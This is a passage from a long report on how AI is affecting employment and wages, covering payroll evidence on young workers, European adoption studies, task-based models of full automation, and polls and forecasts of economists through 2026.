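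### Young workers in American payroll data

The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

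| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

If young people's employment in exposed occupations had kept pace with the rest, it would have grown by 10 percent. Instead it fell by 11 percent, which leaves it 19 percent below that level (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13 and then 16 percent, but those figures were adjusted for what was happening at each firm. Without that adjustment, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it has widened.

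Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, much as German manufacturers did when they installed robots. Young workers in exposed occupations did not lose or leave their jobs more often than others, and base pay hardly adjusted.

Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. Brynjolfsson and colleagues based this distinction on records of how people use Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic.

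### Was AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The timing makes that effect hard to isolate, because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. A review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, cites two studies in which job postings or conditions in exposed occupations worsened before ChatGPT. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result.

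Education makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Among occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap shrinks to 9 points, and the margin of error just includes zero. A general slump in hiring graduates could explain why the gap shrinks. But language models do the kind of work graduates do, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect.

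Data on which employers use AI offer a more direct test. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't. Average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for the decline.

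*Generative AI*, an October 2026 paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports similar results for France. Permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

If AI were replacing junior staff directly, the firms that used it most should have cut hiring most. The Danish and French results are good evidence against this kind of direct replacement. They don't rule out an effect, because firms may hold off hiring juniors if they expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not they use it yet. A firm that adopts AI may also take customers from a competitor that then hires fewer people, as happened with robots in Spain. The Danish records also end before AI could do much of what it can do now. AI probably explains some of the American gap by 2026, but nobody has a reliable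 estimate of how much.

### Why measures of exposure disagree

All these comparisons depend on a ranking of occupations, and the rankings conflict. Some researchers measure exposure by asking people or language models which tasks AI could speed up, while others measure use by counting what people ask chatbots to do. Clerical jobs rank high on exposure but low on use. Privacy rules or fear of lawsuits may also keep a hospital or law firm from using AI for work that AI could do.

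Rankings also go out of date. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relied mainly on one that uses ratings by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and newer models can do far more.

The result also depends on which outcome is measured. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. This seems to contradict the payroll data, but unemployment by occupation will understate AI's effect if AI mainly stops firms from hiring beginners. The official survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job are not counted in any occupation.

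### The national picture

Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab avoided part of this problem by measuring how quickly the whole mix of occupations was changing. They compared the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with similar periods after computers and the internet reached offices. They report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the mix changed only slightly faster this time, and that the change had sped up before ChatGPT appeared. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady. They add that their method would miss small disruptions but would detect a large one.

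American unemployment was still 4 percent in November 2026, although employers had cut a few thousand jobs. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, looked at how many jobs businesses created and eliminated up to the first quarter of 2026, and found that industries more exposed to language models did not differ from others. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, point out that their theory predicts this for the early years of adoption, but that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

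Recent graduates are the group most likely to show harm from AI. SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June to August 2026, when a new class looks for work. They found no significant rise in unemployment relative to earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

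A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found clearer damage by comparing fields of study. Among new graduates in the most exposed fields, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them took work in lower-paying sectors. These results are compatible with Fairlie and Wu's, which averaged over all graduates, because a computer science graduate who works in a shop still counts as employed. So far AI seems to threaten young graduates' earnings more than their employment.

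### Tasks that machines can't do

After earlier machines displaced workers, employment recovered partly because people could move to tasks that machines couldn't do. Autor expected people to keep many of these tasks because engineers couldn't write down the rules for them, but language models learn from examples rather than written rules. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. The systems have improved a great deal since.

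AI can do a task as well as a professional without replacing the professional. Brookings gives the example of radiologists, who are busier and better paid than ever although AI can outperform doctors at reading scans. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, handle unusual cases and take responsibility for mistakes. This is Autor's O-ring argument, which holds as long as some step needs a person. Some tasks still do, but fewer than before, and economists can no longer say with much confidence which ones will continue to need a person.

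### New tasks for people

AI is already creating new tasks. Among Danish chatbot users, about 17 percent had taken on new tasks when their employer promoted chatbots, compared with 8 percent when it did not. These tasks included drafting material with the chatbot, checking its output and writing rules for its use. Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent it on other work. This is some evidence of a reinstatement effect, though the effect has so far been too small to change pay.

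*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a reason to doubt that people will keep such tasks. Korinek and Suh argue that a new job usually combines basic activities that people already did. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If machines can do all of these activities, they can do the new job from the day it appears. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms, automation would then advance as fast as new tasks appeared.

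Economists may also be looking too early and in the wrong place for any jobs AI creates. According to Esposito and Zhang, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while existing firms lost a net average of about 1 million. By 1998, firms started in 1978 or later employed 42 percent of workers on payrolls. Studying only existing firms would have suggested that the computer age was destroying jobs.

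The comparison favors new firms, because they start with no jobs to cut. It shows how jobs normally appear, but it doesn't show that computers created them. Esposito and Zhang also cite studies in which 10 to 20 percent more businesses started up in industries where AI can help founders. That is encouraging, but many small businesses never hire anyone.

### Time to adjust

American farm work shrank over a century, mostly as farmers' children chose other work. In Esposito and Zhang's model, an improvement in AI that arrives all at once cuts paid hours by 4.6 percent. The same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by about 0.25 percent, and that loss disappears after about seven years. The loss is smaller when the improvement is gradual because existing firms have time to expand and founders have time to build new products.

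Firms have been fairly slow to adopt AI. SIEPR reports that only about 20 percent of American firms in the Census Bureau's survey use it, and that only 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. Personal computers took more than a decade to raise measured productivity because firms first had to reorganise their work. Brookings adds that exposed clerical jobs are spread fairly evenly across the country, so AI is less likely than Chinese imports to ruin particular towns.

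Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers have. Over 40 percent of employed Americans use it at work, and Humlum and Vestergaard report that no earlier technology spread among workers so quickly. Once a firm has reorganised around AI, it can also install a better model without buying new machinery, whereas a factory had to buy new looms to upgrade.

That makes retraining riskier, because it pays only if the new occupation stays safe from automation for much longer than the training takes. Young women who would once have become telephone operators could learn to type instead because typing remained a human job for about another fifty years. A student who began a four-year programming degree in autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, graduated in 2026 into a market where AI wrote much of the code.

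The next generation can still restore the employment rate by entering different trades. In the payroll data, exposed occupations employed 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. Their decline reduced the group's employment by about 6 points, and growth in other occupations added back a little over 4, leaving a fall of 1.9 percent, while employment in every older group grew. Other work has therefore replaced most of the lost jobs for young people, and the Census results suggest that some of it pays less.

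### A model in which machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh studied what would happen to wages if AI kept improving until it could do all the work people do, which researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time, and people can do any task. The tasks complement one another, so producing more of one raises the value of the others.

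In an invented economy with the strongest possible complementarity, every product needs all the tasks in fixed proportions. Without machines, its 100 workers produce £1,000 a day, or £10 each. It also has machines that can do as much work as 300 workers, but only on tasks below the threshold.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capacity of the machines, in workers | Output per day | Daily wage | Labour share |
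|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | £1,000 | £10 | 100% |
| 50% | 300 | £2,000 | £20 | 100% |
| 70% | 300 | £3,333 | £33 | 100% |
| 80% | 300 | £4,000 | £10 | 25% |
| 80% | 500 | £5,000 | £50 | 100% |
| 100% | 500 | £6,000 | £10 | 17% |
| 100% | 9,900 | £100,000 | £10 | 1% |

When machines do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output doubles. Some machines stand idle for lack of people to work alongside them, so their owners can't charge for them and workers receive all the income. (With weaker complementarity, owners would keep a share and wages would change more gradually.)

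When machines can do 80 percent of the tasks, the pattern reverses. Only 80 workers are needed for the remaining tasks, so the other 20 have to do the same work as machines. Nobody will pay them more than a machine costs for that work, and competition pulls everyone else's wage down to the same level. Wages fall from £33 to £10 even though a fifth of the tasks still need people.

More machines can reverse this fall. With a capacity of 500, running the machines again takes every available person, and the wage rises to £50. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. But when machines can do every task, adding more of them no longer raises wages. The outcome therefore depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, wages eventually collapse however much people save and invest, but if enough harder tasks always remain, wages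 can rise forever. Korinek and Suh find a maximum plausible because the brain has finite computing power.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar result for people with many different skills. Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic since 2025, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Under these assumptions, a person's wage settles at or below the value of the computing that could replace them. For example, if replacing a translator for a day takes computing that could earn £150 elsewhere, nobody will pay the translator more than £150 a day. The economy keeps growing with the supply of computing while this limit on wages does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

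Total wages need not end up lower than they started. In his proof, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who leave the AI economy and produce things the old way. They would earn what they did before AGI, so a competitive economy must pay workers at least that much in total. In the table, the wage never drops below the original £10. Wages for some skills can still fall sharply while others rise. The proof fails if people also need something scarce, such as land or energy, because they would have to outbid the machines' owners for it.

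Nobody in either model is unemployed, because wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. The long-run employment claim could therefore still hold after AGI, even though growth would no longer raise most people's wages. In the last row of the table, output is £1,000 a day per worker and the daily wage is £10. If workers owned the machines in equal shares, they would be rich and many would probably stop working, so the employment rate would also depend on who owned the machines.

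### Bottlenecks and human service

These results hold only if machines can do every task. If they can't do even one essential task, it becomes a bottleneck, and the people who do it become more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper. The fifth row of the table shows such a case. Essential tasks that machines can't do could include physical repairs in awkward places or decisions that the law requires a person to take responsibility for. Restrepo replies that in the long run, AI could also control the hardware for physical work, and that firms would have a strong incentive to automate the tasks that hold back growth.

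Computing power could be a bottleneck for a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. By that measure, they could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the billions of people who work. This is a rough guide, because a program that writes invoices doesn't need a whole brain's computing. Still, if computing stays scarce, firms will use it where it is most valuable and automate other work slowly. In Restrepo's model, total wages then rise throughout the transition. If computing is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better AI, each advance can suddenly lower pay for the people whose last remaining task it automates.

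People may also prefer to get some services from other people, but Restrepo thinks this matters less than it seems. He imagines an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child superhuman medical care because it lacked "the human touch". He thinks people may still do the work in hospitality and live performance, but the cost of the machine alternative would cap their pay.

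That argument is strong for medicine, where people mainly want to get well. It is weaker for what Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs", such as judge and priest, which society might reserve for people even when machines could do them. If buyers or the law accept only a person, the cap disappears. Suppose that in the last row of the table people spend 5 percent of their income on services that only people may provide. If all 100 workers provide them, each earns about £50 a day instead of £10, and their wages keep pace with the economy. Korinek and Suh say that enough of this work could keep wages growing even after full automation becomes possible.

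Nobody knows how large that share of spending would be. Households have spent more on services as they got richer, but for most services they had no machine to choose instead, so the trend doesn't show how much they would pay for a human provider.

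## How far has professional opinion moved?

Economists can't yet measure what AI will do to employment in the long run, so their forecasts rest heavily on judgement. Surveys show how far that judgement has changed. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of just over 40 prominent economists at American universities, who vote on statements and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The panel voted on machines and jobs in 2014, 2017 and 2026.

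### Three polls of one panel

The Clark Center asked economists in its February 2014 survey, *Robots*, whether they agreed that advancing automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Of the 42 who responded, 34 agreed, three were uncertain, four had no opinion and only Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley disagreed. Nancy Stokey of Chicago, who strongly agreed, remarked that if machines had been reducing employment for two centuries, almost nobody would still be working.

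In the Clark Center's 2017 poll *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, 16 economists on the panel agreed that robots and AI were likely to substantially increase the number of long-term unemployed if labour market institutions and job training stayed the same, while 12 were uncertain and 9 disagreed.

The May 2026 statement was that using AI over the next ten years would substantially raise unemployment rates in advanced countries. Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) gives the results weighted by confidence, so a vote with a confidence of 8 counts twice as much as one with a confidence of 4. The table weights the earlier votes the same way.

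| Poll | Statement, in short | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Automation has not reduced US employment in the past | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| 2017 | Robots and AI will substantially raise long-term unemployment, with institutions and training unchanged | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| 2026 | AI will substantially raise unemployment rates within ten years | Under 10% | Almost two-thirds | A quarter |

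An economist can accept both the 2014 statement, which is about the past, and the 2017 statement, which is about the future, so the 2017 answers do not show that economists had lost faith in the historical record. Of the 16 who expected more long-term unemployment in 2017, 12 had agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment. Angus Deaton of Princeton, who strongly agreed in 2014, expected trouble in 2017 only because "the policies needed to prevent it will not be forthcoming". Michael Greenstone of Chicago said the key was the length of the adjustment, and that recent research, including Acemoglu and Restrepo's, suggested it could be long. A long adjustment is consistent with the claim about long-run employment.

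The 2026 comments also suggest that panellists have not changed their view of the history. Aaron Edlin of Berkeley and Iván Werning of MIT both wrote that earlier technologies had not caused high unemployment, but that AI might be different.

Between 2017 and 2026, the share of the panel expecting a substantial rise in unemployment fell from 43 percent to under 10. Some of that fall must come from the wording. If the long-term unemployed went from 1 to 2 percent of the labour force, their number would double, but the unemployment rate might rise by only one percentage point. The 2026 statement also did not rule out better training or new policies, and it covered only ten years. The panel had changed too, and ten of its 45 members in 2026 had not been on it for either earlier poll. Abhijit Banerjee, the only panellist to agree strongly in 2017, and William Nordhaus, the only one to disagree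 strongly, did not answer in 2026.

The share who disagreed stayed at about a quarter, while the uncertain group doubled. If the gentler wording had simply reassured the 2017 pessimists, the share who disagreed should have grown. The two statements differ so much that this is weak evidence of a change of mind, but it suggests growing doubt in both directions.

### Following three panellists

Larry Samuelson of Yale wrote in 2014 that automation could displace many people but had not reduced long-run employment. In 2017 he agreed, with a confidence of 8, that long-term unemployment would rise substantially, though he thought retraining and suitable institutions could do a lot to prevent it. In 2026 he expected AI to eliminate many types of jobs and probably create many new ones, "just as with previous technological innovations". The three comments are compatible, and the last is closest to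 the traditional view.

Daron Acemoglu moved further. He agreed with the 2014 statement with a confidence of 9. By 2017 he was uncertain about the future, citing recent research that industrial robots had reduced employment, and noted that AI might have different effects. In his 2026 comment, recorded by the Clark Center, he said that unemployment depends on what AI companies and other businesses choose to build. He thought AI that helped workers would not cause unemployment, but that the companies were not pursuing that kind of AI.

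Hoynes was the only panelist who disagreed about the past, but she did not become the most pessimistic about the future. She was uncertain in 2017, with a confidence of 9, and in 2026 she was more confident that inequality would rise and low wages would fall than that unemployment would rise.

Several others doubted that unemployment was the right measure. Erik Hurst of Chicago observed that technologies that displace workers usually reduce labor force participation rather than raise unemployment. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation was more likely. An economist could therefore vote "disagree" in 2026 and still expect the employment rate to fall.

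### Pay was always more contested

Panellists have never agreed about wages as much as they did about past employment. In 2014 they also considered whether information technology and automation were a central reason American median wages had stagnated over the previous decade. Fifteen agreed, 13 were uncertain and 9 disagreed. Many of the doubters named other causes, such as trade or the cost of health care.

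In a 2017 survey, 33 of the 38 economists who responded agreed that robots and AI would probably create gains large enough to compensate the workers who lost out. But several added that nobody would pay the compensation. Anil Kashyap of Chicago pointed to the poor record of the American programme for workers displaced by trade.

By May 2026, more than half the panel, weighted by confidence, expected AI to reduce the earnings potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, and only 13 percent disagreed. Nearly 70 percent thought AI would make the returns to education much more uncertain. The panel was more confident that AI would reduce some people's pay than that it would put people out of work.

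### What economists forecast when asked for numbers

An economist who answers "uncertain" may expect little change but not be sure, or may think a collapse and a boom equally likely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for numbers instead. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists received $100 an hour.

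Respondents first gave the odds of three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

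The average economist gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, first overall and then under each scenario. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Recent value | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI advances rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
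| Participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour share | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

Overall, the economists expected growth to stay close to its recent rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises their written reasons, which were based heavily on history. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and no rich country has sustained growth above 10 percent a year. The economists also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy.

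The economists forecast a participation rate for 2050 nearly 4 points below the Congressional Budget Office's projection of about 62 percent. Karger and colleagues describe the overall decline in participation as consistent with demographic change, but the Congressional Budget Office's projection also allows for ageing. Even if AI advanced slowly, the economists expected a rate of only 59.2 percent, so most of the gap has little to do with rapid AI. They may have assumed that the decline of the past two decades would continue.

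If AI advances rapidly, the survey's medians put 55 percent of adults in the labour force and 6 percent of those out of work, so about 52 percent of adults would have jobs (0.55 × 0.94). The same calculation gives about 56 percent if AI advances slowly and about 60 percent for early 2025. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they imply that the typical economist in the survey expects the employment rate in 2050 to be 4 or 5 points lower with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. That contradicts the long-run employment claim, unless the economy is still adjusting in 2050.

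Karger and colleagues put AI's part of the decline at about 10 million jobs. They multiplied the 4.2-point difference in participation between the slow and rapid scenarios by 270 million adults, which gives 11 million, then rounded down. Not all of these people would have lost a job against their will, since some might retire early because they had become richer.

In their overall forecast, the economists also expected median household income to grow by about 0.5 percent a year, much more slowly than the economy, and the share of income going to workers to fall. They expected most households to gain, but owners of capital to gain more.

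### What they disagreed about

In 2025 Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, argued that economists disagree about the future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variation in the forecasts.

Suppose one economist gives rapid AI a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, roughly the gap between the lower and upper quarters of the sample. If both think rapid AI would lower participation by 4 points, their overall forecasts differ by only about half a point (0.13 × 4). But if they agree on the odds and one expects rapid AI to lower participation by 2 points while the other expects 15, they disagree a great deal about its effect.

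Economists' disagreement about what would happen within a scenario accounted for 40 percent of the total variation in their forecasts of labor force participation in 2050. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.2 percent. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty, mostly about what would happen within a scenario. If AI advanced rapidly, the economists' typical 80 percent range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5 percent, a historic collapse, to 61 percent, almost no change from today.

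So these economists disagree about the economics of how quickly firms would adopt AI and whether new jobs would appear. But the survey probably understates disagreement about AI itself, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit and two people who both chose it may have pictured very different machines. One may also have imagined very capable software and clumsy robots. Karger and colleagues think this ambiguity mattered little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same direction, expecting faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

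The sample is also less eminent than the Forecasting Research Institute's phrase "leading economists" might suggest. Only two of the 69 came from the group of well-known economists. The rest had published on AI or growth, or worked in strong departments, and as a group they were younger and more European than the people invited. Reweighting by experience and region changed the results little, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on a survey.

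A smaller Wall Street Journal survey in June 2026 asked about the popular claim more directly, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Of the 16 leading economists questioned, eight expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a net loss, and only three expected the net gain that the claim predicts.

### "We Must Act Now"

On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Cunningham and Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, released a four-sentence statement with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios printed it in full in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They cite risks that include "large-scale job displacement"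 and opportunities such as much higher living standards. They urge economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand these changes and to steer AI towards complementing people.

Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed. Signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson on the right, and included Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. According to Silicon Canals, people at AI companies signed for themselves, not for their employers. One of the organisers, Korinek, was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic.

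Signatures on the statement are a poor measure of what economists expect. Each prediction contains "may" or "could", so someone who gave mass displacement a 5 percent chance could honestly sign. A signer could also expect displacement and still believe that technology creates more jobs than it destroys in the long run. And there is no count of the economists who saw the statement and declined to sign. The signatures do show that many prominent economists, who would once have answered such fears by citing the historical record, now think the possibility serious enough to prepare for.

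John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and he thought that government steering had destroyed nuclear power. The steam engine supports his case if we look at living standards over a century, but less so if we look at British workers in the early 1800s, whose real wages barely grew for decades. Cochrane's stronger point is that the statement names no policy, so nobody can tell whether it would help. Acemoglu replied that the AI companies' current goal of matching human abilities amounts to an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, and that redirecting it should come first.

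### Economists whom new AI systems persuaded

When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, did not think it would transform the economy, because it made too many mistakes for professional work. He changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that worked through problems step by step. He told the New York Times that the technology might be as big an event as the Industrial Revolution, or bigger (reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, 2026).

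Molly Kinder of Brookings was one of the researchers whose comparison of job mixes found no sign of an AI jobs apocalypse. She changed her mind in the spring of 2026, without any new employment data, after experimenting with Anthropic's coding tool and other AI agents. She concluded that she no longer needed students and recent graduates for basic research, the kind of work she had done when she was starting out.

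Furman made a similar judgement about the Council of Economic Advisers. In October 2026 he said he would "somewhat regretfully" choose current AI systems over 20 staff who had doctorates or were working towards them, and many friends and former colleagues objected. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he regretted the provocative example but defended the claim. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's 35 people did when he ran it. He added that reproducing past work differs from deciding what the Council should do next. He also worried that "unrealistic denials of risks and tradeoffs" would keep economists from facing what was happening in parts of the labour market.

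These are reasonable grounds for changing one's mind about what AI can do, and economists can judge economic research better than they can judge most other things. But desk research is among the work most exposed to AI, so economists may generalise too readily from their own jobs to those of nurses and electricians. Kinder limited the point to people who could do their jobs "locked in a closet with a computer". Martha Gimbel, who worked with Kinder on the job-mix study, objects that the debate focuses too much on what technology can do. Many hospitals kept patients' records on paper for decades after they could have digitised them.

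Even before recent models, Korinek had long argued that economists should prepare for machines that do everything better than people. He thinks it is emotionally understandable that his colleagues avoid such scenarios, but a bad idea in practice. He also thinks the American safety net, which is designed to help people through temporary shocks, might now face a permanent one.

### Economists who mostly stayed put

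Acemoglu signed the July statement but doubts that AI will soon match human abilities in general. Before winning the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, he estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In May 2026, Digital Today reported that his view had not changed much, because studies had yet to show a clear effect on employment or layoffs. A month later he told Fortune (2026) that current models still fail where human judgement matters most. Yet he also asked what would happen to democracy if 30 or 40 percent of new graduates could not find jobs. He is more sceptical than Korinek about the technology but just as worried about where companies are taking it, so both could sign the statement.

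David Autor's views changed in a similar way. In 2014 he strongly agreed that automation had not reduced employment, though he noted that it did reduce it temporarily. In 2017 he wrote that he did not yet see evidence that this time was different. Autor (2024) called the fear that AI would leave fewer jobs "misplaced", when three-quarters of American adults held it. In July 2026 he and the other directors of MIT's Stone Center signed the statement. Less than two weeks later, MIT SHASS's *The AI jobs apocalypse probably isn't coming anytime soon* (2026) quoted him as saying many people had noticed that the world was "not changing as fast as they predicted". By then he supported preparing for a large shock but did not forecast one.

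Alex Tabarrok of George Mason University defends the traditional view with few qualifications. In *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he pointed out that American working hours have fallen by about 40 percent since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment. He argued that an economy in which 60 percent of people work full time does as much work as one in which everybody works a three-day week. The total hours are the same, but the two economies distribute income very differently, and AI won't determine which one we get. He also said that AI had so far only increased the number of jobs. Job totals can't show that, since they would probably have risen without AI.

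### Brynjolfsson and the payroll data

Erik Brynjolfsson is the clearest example of an economist whose concern rests on employment data. In August 2026, the technology site Slashdot ran a story headlined *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, as if he had changed sides. In the interview it quotes, he forecast that unemployment in 2030 would look unremarkable and that productivity would grow faster. But he also called the harm to entry-level workers "real, persistent and widening" and repeated that "we must act now".

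Brynjolfsson's research was always narrower than its reputation suggested. The 2025 version of the payroll study already found little effect on older workers. The August 2026 revision, summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), strengthened the finding about young workers but added reasons for caution about its cause. For example, the gap was larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, and part of it had begun to open before people used generative AI widely. The new evidence changed Brynjolfsson's estimates but didn't turn him from a pessimist into an optimist. He expects overall employment to hold up and the route into some careers to narrow, which would leave the long-run employment claim intact.

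### Evidence or capabilities?

Economists changed their minds about trade because of what had already happened to workers. After years of research on the China shock, Krugman admitted that he had neglected particular industries and towns. Studies of robots changed Acemoglu's views in the same way. With AI, opinions have mostly changed before the effects on workers have appeared. Imas, Kinder and Furman cite what the software can do, and economists who look mainly at employment statistics have changed their views less.

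Advances in AI's capabilities alone have not changed economic forecasts much either. In February 2026, another expert panel thought rapid AI progress was more likely than Karger's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same. The two panels had different members, so the comparison is rough. It fits Karger and colleagues' main result, though, because economists who disagree about how economies absorb technology can all become more impressed by AI and still disagree.

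Some of this reluctance may come from unfamiliarity. Krugman, in *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?*, wrote that economists in general don't know enough about the technology to make an informed judgement. Others know it well and still haven't seen it affect jobs. Daniel Rock, a University of Pennsylvania economist who has studied AI's economic impact, told the New York Times in spring 2026 that he didn't think AI had hit the labour market yet, "but I think it's coming".

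## When should a historical base rate lose authority?

People who expect AI to follow the old pattern and people who don't can agree on almost everything that has happened so far. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists about AI and jobs mostly disagreed about causes and forecasts, and rarely about current facts. Only 37 percent of the pairs of opposing arguments about jobs contradicted each other, compared with 82 percent for arguments about whether AI threatens human survival. Podcast guests are not a sample of economists, but economists also seem to know the same history and differ over how much weight it deserves.

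### The outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, the members privately estimated how long they would need to finish the draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along but had not used it. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

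In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls a forecast based on the details of a case the inside view, and one based on the outcomes of similar cases the outside view. He admits that the outside view's accuracy in his example was a fluke and doesn't prove that the method works. The argument for the method is that people neglect statistics on similar cases, partly because they tend to treat each problem as unique, as Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

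Past cases and present details can also be combined. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, recommended starting from the average of the reference class and moving towards one's own estimate only as far as one's accuracy justifies:

forecast = class average + r × (own estimate − class average)

The correlation between past forecasts and outcomes, r, is 0 for a useless forecaster and 1 for a perfect one. If an editor expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, similar novels average 4,000 and r is 0.6, the adjusted forecast is 4,000 plus 0.6 of the 8,000 difference, or 8,800.

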